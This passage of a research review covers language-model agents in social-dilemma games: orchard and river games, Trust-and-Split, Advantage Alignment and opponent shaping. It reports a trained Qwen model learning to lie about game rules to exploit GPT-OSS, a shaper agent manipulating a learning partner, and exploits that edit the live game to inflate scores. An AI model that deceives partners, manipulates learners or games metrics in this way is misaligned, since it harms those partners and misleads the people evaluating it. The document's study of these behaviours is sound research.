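Guo and colleagues then put five models into the same game: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But the models that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself.

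In OpenHarvest, Claude could not stop the mixed group from emptying the orchard as quickly as the weaker models did on their own, and its score fell to their level. Claude still tried to pick apples at their best stage but no longer left any to regrow.

A single cooperator affects the two resources differently. Under the original Clean Up rules, waste arrives at an average of one cell every two steps, so one agent that clears waste at that rate can hold the river steady whatever the others do. In an orchard, no agent can make up for what the others eat. If five agents eat at the same speed and one stops, the apples last only 25% longer, ignoring regrowth, and the other four eat the ones it spared.

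The two games also differ in their incentives. To measure these, the researchers told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score, and varied the number of each in a team. In OpenHarvest, selfish copies earned more than cooperators however many cooperators were in the team. In OpenCleanup, a selfish copy earned more than a cooperator when the other four agents cooperated. When the other four were selfish, a cooperator earned more than a selfish copy, because apples grow only if someone cleans. OpenCleanup therefore resembles the game of chicken, in which players have an incentive to exploit cooperators (greed) but not to defect when others defect (fear).

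Claude's cleaning in the mixed group could therefore have been selfish. Guo and colleagues say that Claude lost out by cleaning, and it did earn less than it did in a team of copies. But to judge whether Claude was generous, we need to compare its earnings with what it would have earned if it had stopped cleaning, which might have been even less.

A lone cooperator can also do more for an orchard if it can punish. In the Harvest game of Hughes and colleagues, conservation improved when just one of the five agents disliked earning less than the others. It fined agents that took too much, and each fine took 50 points from the offender and only 1 from the punisher. The agents in that game learned over many episodes, and the fines used up much of the group's gains. In OpenHarvest, an agent hit by a beam loses no points, but it misses 12 steps and has to walk back. One Claude agent in the mixed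 group noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice "did not stop it". Agents in OpenCleanup cannot punish free-riders.

### Misunderstanding or a correct reading of the others?

An agent may overharvest because it does not understand regrowth or because it expects the others to take whatever it leaves. For Claude, the agents' notes better support the second explanation. After the first trial of one episode, an agent wrote that it and a teammate had eaten a patch bare and killed it, and resolved to "Never take the last 3 of a patch." From the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents had concluded that restraint was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

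Those rivals were copies of Claude, but the prompt left this out. Each agent saw others strip the patches and decided to eat faster, which gave the others more reason to do the same. The lesson each agent drew was accurate, but the team made it true by acting on it, much as in mutual defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the mixed group, the lesson was accurate without being self-fulfilling. Claude's agent wrote that apples it left uneaten mostly went to others, and the orchard's quick depletion supports this.

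The agents that left the river cleaning to others were less good at predicting what their teammates would do. After two trials in which its teammates had cleaned, a GPT-6 Sol agent reasonably planned to "let them clean while I harvest". By step 116 of the third trial, it could see no apples in the orchard and all four teammates were standing there, so it headed for the river with a tool for dark waste. It understood that apples depend on cleaning, but it had not anticipated that the others might adopt the same plan.

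The evidence is less clear for the models that always stripped the orchard early. They may have been responding sensibly to fast competitors, or they may have been unable to plan around regrowth. Every experiment in OpenSocialJax used five agents, so none shows whether these models could look after an orchard alone. A single-agent control would matter most for small models, whose mistakes can be basic. For example, the untrained model in Mao and Perrault (2026), *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, would look highly cooperative if judged only by its choices. It chose the cleaning beam in about 96% of its Clean Up moves, but it never turned to face the waste.

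Notes are better evidence of an agent's reasons than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the agent rereads its notes before each later move. But the published quotations were selected, and a note can influence a decision without being its main cause.

### How far the results reach

Each model had only three episodes, each with a different map and different hidden rules. That is enough to show that no team kept its orchard alive for 400 steps, but a small gap between two models could easily come from chance. The ranking also partly reflects how much reasoning each model used. Claude used a medium setting and GLM a low one, while DeepSeek did not reason at all because its reasoning had become too long.

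The ban on communication probably made cooperation harder. Agents that can't talk have no way to agree on how many apples to leave or whose turn it is to clean. In GovSim, groups without discussions overused their resource more. Claude's agents still coordinated to some extent by watching which tools the others used and choosing a complementary one.

The results also depend on the memory harness. It records the effect of every tool and the value of every apple, so the agents do less of the state tracking themselves. It also shows each agent its own score but never the team's. An agent that stops cleaning and eats more apples immediately sees its own score rise, but not how much its teammates lost. The same models could behave differently if the harness also reported the team's total, given how much the format of the record changed play in the traffic game.

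### Policies written as code

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, tested the effect of such feedback on a model that writes a Python program to choose every agent's moves, rather than choosing each move itself. Ten agents run the same program for 1,000 steps of Clean Up or Gathering, the game of apples and beams described earlier. The model sees the result and revises the program, three times in all.

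In one condition, the model learned only the average score per agent. In the other, it also received measures of the group's total reward, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the game they were still collecting apples, and how little they attacked each other. The instructions asked for the highest average score in both cases. The table gives the average points per agent:

| Game and model | First program | Revised with score only | Revised with social measures too |
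|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −101 | 114 | 137 |
| Clean Up, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 179 | 275 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185 | 347 | 353 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 371 | 458 | 459 |

Scores can be negative because each use of the cleaning beam subtracts a point in this version. The extra measures helped in Clean Up and made almost no difference in Gathering. Gallego explains this by what he calls feedback aliasing, in which different mistakes produce the same score. Suppose a team averages 160 points with four cleaners but 100 with either two or six. A model given only the score of 100 has no basis for choosing between adding cleaners and removing them. Too few cleaners lower the sustainability measure because apples run out early, whereas too many lower the equality measure because the cleaners lose points so that others can collect apples.

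The programs are consistent with this explanation. One program written with only the score as feedback allowed just four of the ten agents ever to clean, each at a fixed level of pollution. Another, written with the social measures as well, assigned more cleaners as pollution rose and moved them to where the beam would hit the most waste. In Gathering, the fuller feedback led to a program that gave each agent the cells it could reach first and never fired, while the score alone led to one that wasted moves on fighting.

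The explanation still needs a direct test. Each condition had only three runs, and Gemini's results in Clean Up overlapped, ranging from 116 to 257 points with the score alone and from 144 to 349 with the extra measures. The feedback also defined each measure in words, including one for whether resources last, and these definitions may have worked as a hint. Supplying the definitions without the numbers would show how much the numbers contributed.

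These programs also involve no conflict of interest. All ten agents run the same code, and a model that maximises their average score also maximises the group's total, so it is not penalised for giving one agent the unpleasant job. The task therefore tests whether a model can design a cooperative plan, which both models could do when they saw the whole map and had a chance to revise. It does not test whether an agent would follow the plan when another agent gets the apples.

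Programs can also manipulate the social measures, because each one receives the live game and can alter it. Gallego found no cheating in the ordinary runs. But when he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it produced five, including one that moved an agent directly onto apples and one that put its rivals out of play. Some exploits raised the social measures along with the score, so a high sustainability figure is evidence of cooperation only if the software stops programs from editing the game.

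## Training agents in multi-turn dilemmas

Testing a finished model can't separate the effect of a game's incentives from habits the model already had. Researchers can separate them better by training models in the game. Each model plays many times, and training makes the moves that led to more points more likely. If models from several developers start out playing differently and end up playing alike, the incentives and the training method explain the result better than the models' earlier habits do.

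Piche and colleagues ran such an experiment with open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing goods, each with two players and ten rounds.

### Trust-and-Split

In Split No-Comm, the simpler of the two division games, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points, depending on its type and which player gets it. Both players see all the values, but they cannot talk.

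Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. The players divide ten coins in each round, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, never the same as the other. The player whose hand beats the other's values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Neither knows who has the upper hand until they talk. Each sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If their claims, p and r, add up to ten or less, each gets what it claimed. Otherwise the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims, so the player who claims p receives

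10 × p / (p + r).

Both then see the hands and the claims, so a lie comes out before the next round.

Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, so each coin is worth 10 points to her and 1 to him:

| | Alice claims | Bob claims | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bob is greedy | 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Bob persuades Alice that he has the upper hand | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

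By claiming all the coins, Bob gains 5 points and costs Alice 50. But he will have the upper hand in about half the rounds, and then he will want Alice to leave the coins to him. If both players are honest about their hands, the average points per round are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Be greedy** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

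The game is a prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation and a large loss. If Bob's greed makes Alice greedy for the rest of the game, he gains 5 points once and then loses an average of 22.5 points in each later round.

### Ordinary training leads to greed

In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better a player does after taking it than the player does on average from the same situation. To estimate advantages, Piche and colleagues ran several games with the same sequence of hands. If Alice earns 300 points from round five onwards in one game and an average of 250 in the others, her moves in round five of that game have an advantage of 50. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely.

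Each agent first trained against a copy of itself and was rewarded only for its own points. Every model family ended at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative and drifted towards defection. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly scored above the greedy payoff before falling to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to it. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then each claimed all ten coins, and lying would have gained them nothing against a partner who claimed everything anyway.

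Two agents that retaliated against greed could have earned 50 points a round each instead of 27.5, so the incentives alone did not force this outcome. A fixed last round does not seem to explain it either, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length. The more likely cause is that ordinary training treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Claiming more coins earns more against a partner who doesn't react, so both agents learn to do it, and both then earn less. Qwen3's written reasoning about extortionate partners included the same mistaken assumption that its own move would not affect theirs.

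Rewarding each agent for both players' combined points stopped the greedy behavior. Two agents trained this way earned 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But when one of them played against a greedy agent, it earned 17.5 points and the greedy agent earned 50.6. An agent rewarded only for the total has no reason to punish a partner who takes too much.

### Exploiting models that never trained in the game

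Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that was not trained during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more in Trust-and-Split while GPT-OSS earned less. The small model had learned to misstate the rules of rock-paper-scissors. In one kind of exchange, it had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock. The small model claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get most of the coins, and GPT-OSS agreed.

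GPT-5 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, accepted similar claims. The exploitation began after about 150 training steps. The researchers ran this experiment only once, and it cost roughly $300 in fees.

Both OpenAI models used a low reasoning setting, and in one conversation printed in the paper, GPT-OSS used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not question what its partner had told it. A model that reasoned longer might notice a falsehood as obvious as the denial that rock beats scissors. But the attacker found this weakness by trial and error, without being told to lie, and could presumably look for another if this one stopped working. The target had no chance to adapt. A test against ordinary partners would not have revealed the problem, because few of them would think of telling this lie.

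### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that cooperate without becoming easy victims, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. Let aₜ be the agent's own advantage in round t and bₜ the partner's. Ordinary training weights the agent's move by aₜ alone. Advantage Alignment weights it by

aₜ + βγ · bₜ · (γaₜ₋₁ + γ²aₜ₋₂ + …).

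The sum in brackets measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent. Recent rounds get more weight because γ is below 1. The factor bₜ measures how good the current moves are for the partner, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The term favours moves that help the partner if earlier rounds went well for the agent, and moves that hurt the partner if they went badly.

For example, suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the partner, and that defecting has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −3 for the partner. Take β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, and count only the previous round, which had an advantage of either 2 or −2 for the agent. The extra term then has a size of 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43, and the moves receive these weights:

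| | Previous round went well | Previous round went badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 + 2.43 = 1.43 | −1 − 2.43 = −3.43 |
| **Defect** | 1 − 2.43 = −1.43 | 1 + 2.43 = 3.43 |

Ordinary training would favour defection in both columns. With the extra term, training favours cooperation after a good round and defection after a bad one, which is close to tit-for-tat.

The formula comes from asking how an agent can influence a partner who is also learning. Duque and colleagues assume the partner wants to maximise its own points and chooses an action more often the more it expects to earn from it. Suppose Bob leaves the coins to Alice in round three, which is good for her. Alice can no longer affect that choice, but she can leave the coins to him in round four, when he has the upper hand. Bob's restraint in round three then earns him more, so he becomes more likely to repeat it. The extra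 term credits Alice's later move for this effect, and also credits her for making Bob's greed unprofitable.

An earlier method, LOLA, achieved something similar by simulating the partner's next learning step, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it infeasible for language models. Advantage Alignment needs only the two players' advantages. The training software therefore needs both players' points, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player sees.

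Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection. The term can therefore help learners avoid mutual defection, but it doesn't help them leave once they have settled there. If β is too large, agents can also increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

### Payoffs and robustness

The next table shows the average points per round in the two division games. Full cooperation would earn each player 127.5 in Split No-Comm and 50 in Trust-and-Split. For pairs of different agents, the first number is the score of the agent named first.

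| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Aligned and aligned | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Aligned and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Aligned and cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The aligned agents, trained with Advantage Alignment, earned much more with each other than greedy agents did and lost little to greedy partners. Some of that loss occurs because they start by cooperating, as tit-for-tat does. When a partner in Trust-and-Split claimed too much, one aligned agent retaliated, then cooperated again once the partner did.

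Piche and colleagues trained eight pairs per game from different random starting points, and two of the eight became greedy in each division game. If those two earned the usual greedy payoff in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 points, so a typical successful pair scored higher than the figure in the table.

The two failed runs also affect the last row, where the aligned agents seem to exploit unconditional cooperators. If the agents from those runs played like ordinary greedy agents, they could account for the whole gap in Trust-and-Split. In Split No-Comm, the six successful agents would still have earned about 131 points to their partners' 114, so at least in that game, the agents took some advantage of partners who never retaliated. Their reward makes this unsurprising, since they had learned to treat a partner well in order to influence its behaviour.

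Removing the extra term made every run greedy again. The agent played an older version of itself in half of its games, and without those older opponents, its payoff in Split No-Comm fell to the greedy level. Estimating advantages from games with different hands instead of the same hands stopped agents from learning to cooperate in Trust-and-Split. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the division games.

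The most demanding test trained a new agent, by the ordinary method and for its own points only, against an aligned agent that was no longer learning. The new agent learned to cooperate because its partner already punished greed, so greed lowered its own score within the same game. The ordinary method therefore produced greed against a copy that was also learning, lies against GPT-OSS, and cooperation against a partner that reciprocated, which means that predicting the effect of a selfish reward requires knowing whom the agent trains with.

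### Steering another learner

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) showed that an agent can also influence a learning partner in order to exploit it. Using a method called ShapeLLM, they trained two copies of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), a learner and a shaper, on simple repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The learner updated after every 20-round game to improve its own score. The shaper updated only after five of these games. It also saw a running count of all the outcomes so far, so it could detect how the learner was changing and benefit from changes it had caused.

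Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point a round each. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and the learner 0.10. To reach these averages, the shaper must have defected in about 97% of rounds while the learner cooperated in nearly all of them. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly.

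The shaper succeeded against learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. It did somewhat less well when the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, scoring 3.50 points to the learner's 0.53. Extra information alone did not explain the shaper's success, since both players still ended up defecting when an ordinary learner also received a count of outcomes within each game.

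Garcia Segura and colleagues also steered a learner towards cooperation, but only after raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. They left the learner's payoffs unchanged. This made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome, and the pair reached it almost every time, with 5.88 points for the shaper and 2.86 for the learner. When the shaper was instead rewarded for the sum of both scores, it cooperated while the learner defected, much as greedy agents exploited cooperators in Trust-and-Split. In a stag hunt, where the unmodified payoffs already favour mutual cooperation, a shaper raised both players' average scores from 1.30 to 3.96.

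The shaper in ShapeLLM saw more and planned over a longer period than its partner. Advantage Alignment trains both sides in the same way, which may be why it tends to produce reciprocity rather than one-sided exploitation. The danger shown in ShapeLLM applies mainly to agents that keep learning from their interactions. The ShapeLLM experiment also used one small model, which answered with a single word or letter and could not reason about why its partner kept defecting.

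### Moral rewards

An earlier approach was to reward moral conduct directly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained the same small Gemma 2 model on the same prisoner's dilemma with four kinds of reward:

- the agent's own points;
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and nothing otherwise (the "deontological" reward);
- the sum of both players' points (the "utilitarian" reward);
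- the agent's own points combined with the penalty.

The model rewarded for its own points learned to defect against a tit-for-tat partner. Tennant and colleagues treat this as the expected equilibrium, although always defecting against tit-for-tat earns less than cooperating, as in the earlier example. The model probably learned to defect because training gave each move credit only for the points from its own round. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, the standard version of the software library that both teams used supports only such single-step training. By contrast, the newcomer that learned to cooperate with an aligned agent received credit for its points over the rest of the game. Training can therefore produce the short-sighted agent described earlier, which ruins the pasture, even in a game where patience earns more points.

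The moral rewards worked as intended. The model trained with only the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model reached mutual cooperation. Models that had first learned to be selfish became more cooperative when the reward was switched to a moral one halfway through training.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other games, including a stag hunt and chicken, with new labels for the actions. The rule against defecting on a cooperator carried over well. The utilitarian model carried over a habit of cooperating rather than the goal of raising the total payoff. It cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where the total was highest if players defected.

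Another check suggests that part of what the models learned was even shallower. Their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, because they had come to associate each label with a particular kind of move. Even in some prompts with no payoffs, they tended to choose familiar labels in the same pattern.

### Small models by the river and in the orchard

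Unlike the games above, Clean Up and Commons Harvest have a resource that the players can use up. Mao and Perrault trained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on these river and orchard games, with seven agents in each. They rewarded every agent for the whole team's apples. An agent that cleaned the river therefore received the same reward as those that ate the apples, which removed the conflict of interest that makes these games social dilemmas. As in Gallego's experiment, the results show only whether models can cooperate when doing so doesn't reduce their own reward.

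The models first needed help with movement. When one model had to choose every step and turn without help, training made it worse. It fired the cleaning beam without facing the waste on 96% of its moves before training and 98% after. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the agent tries, and this agent never tried turning.

Mao and Perrault gave the agents a list of feasible actions, such as "eat apple" or "clean dirt" at a given place, and used a program to compute the steps for each one. With the list and training, the four models averaged 60 to 106 apples per game in Clean Up, compared with none before.

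Each agent also had its own small set of trainable weights on top of the shared model. In the run the researchers examined, three of the seven agents became eaters, three became cleaners and one hardly moved, although nobody had assigned roles. When all seven shared one set of trainable weights, they behaved alike and collected almost nothing. To divide the work, identical agents would have had to take turns or choose different jobs based on what each could see, and these agents did not learn to do either.

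In Commons Harvest, an untrained team with the menu killed all six patches by about step 200. A trained team kept an average of 2.5 patches alive until the end at step 400, mostly because about two agents harvested while the others waited. The team's average harvest rose from 77 apples to 98. An agent loses nothing by waiting when everyone shares the harvest. If each agent had received only its own apples, the ones that waited would have earned little, and training would probably have taught them to harvest instead. In OpenSocialJax, where each agent read in its prompt that only its own apples counted, every team stripped its orchard.

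The study also includes a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which either of two cooks can make soup alone. A trained pair delivered about six soups per game, but in one such pair the second cook chose to wait 72% of the time. In another kitchen, where neither cook could finish a soup alone, a trained pair delivered seven to eight soups together and none separately. A rising team score is therefore evidence of cooperation only if a single agent could not have earned it.

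### What carries over

The evidence on new partners is encouraging but narrow. Aligned agents did reasonably well against greedy agents and against a new agent trained specifically to beat them, but all the agents started from the same Qwen model. Piche and colleagues did not test them with people, with other companies' models or in groups of more than two. Punishing one free-rider is harder in a larger group, because taking more from a shared fund also hurts everyone else.

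*You Only Align Once* (2026) trains a few "seed agents" that are meant to spread cooperation through a group. The training examples come from Kimi-K2, a model that cooperated well in the Red-Black Game, an exercise based on the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers kept examples in which the agent cooperated and gave principled reasons for it, whatever its opponent had done. An agent that learned to cooperate unconditionally from these examples could be exploited like the unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split, unless its arguments change how others behave.

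Transfer between games is less certain. Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each of their games and did not test an agent from one in another. Tennant and colleagues found transfer, but only between small payoff tables with similar prompts. The training recipe also did not transfer easily between models. When Piche and colleagues applied their Qwen settings to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 without adjusting them, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed answers.

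The games with separate rewards also include little of what a changing state adds to a dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, an agent must remember how its partner has behaved, but ten new coins arrive each round however greedy the players were. The experiments on the river and the orchard have a lasting state but use a shared reward. Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Commons Harvest and claim the best results so far, which suggests that the method can work when a resource can run out. But they used small networks trained for that one game, and a language model would have to connect a greedy act to a loss that may appear hundreds of steps later.

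Frontier models have not gone through this training, so we can't infer how they behave from the greed of the small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Most developers train a model to complete tasks, with no rival learning alongside it. The results are more relevant to a company that further trains such a model on the profit from its negotiations. If its trading partners do the same, their agents could all become greedier without anyone intending it. A company that leaves its model unchanged faces a different risk, because a competitor can practise against that model indefinitely.
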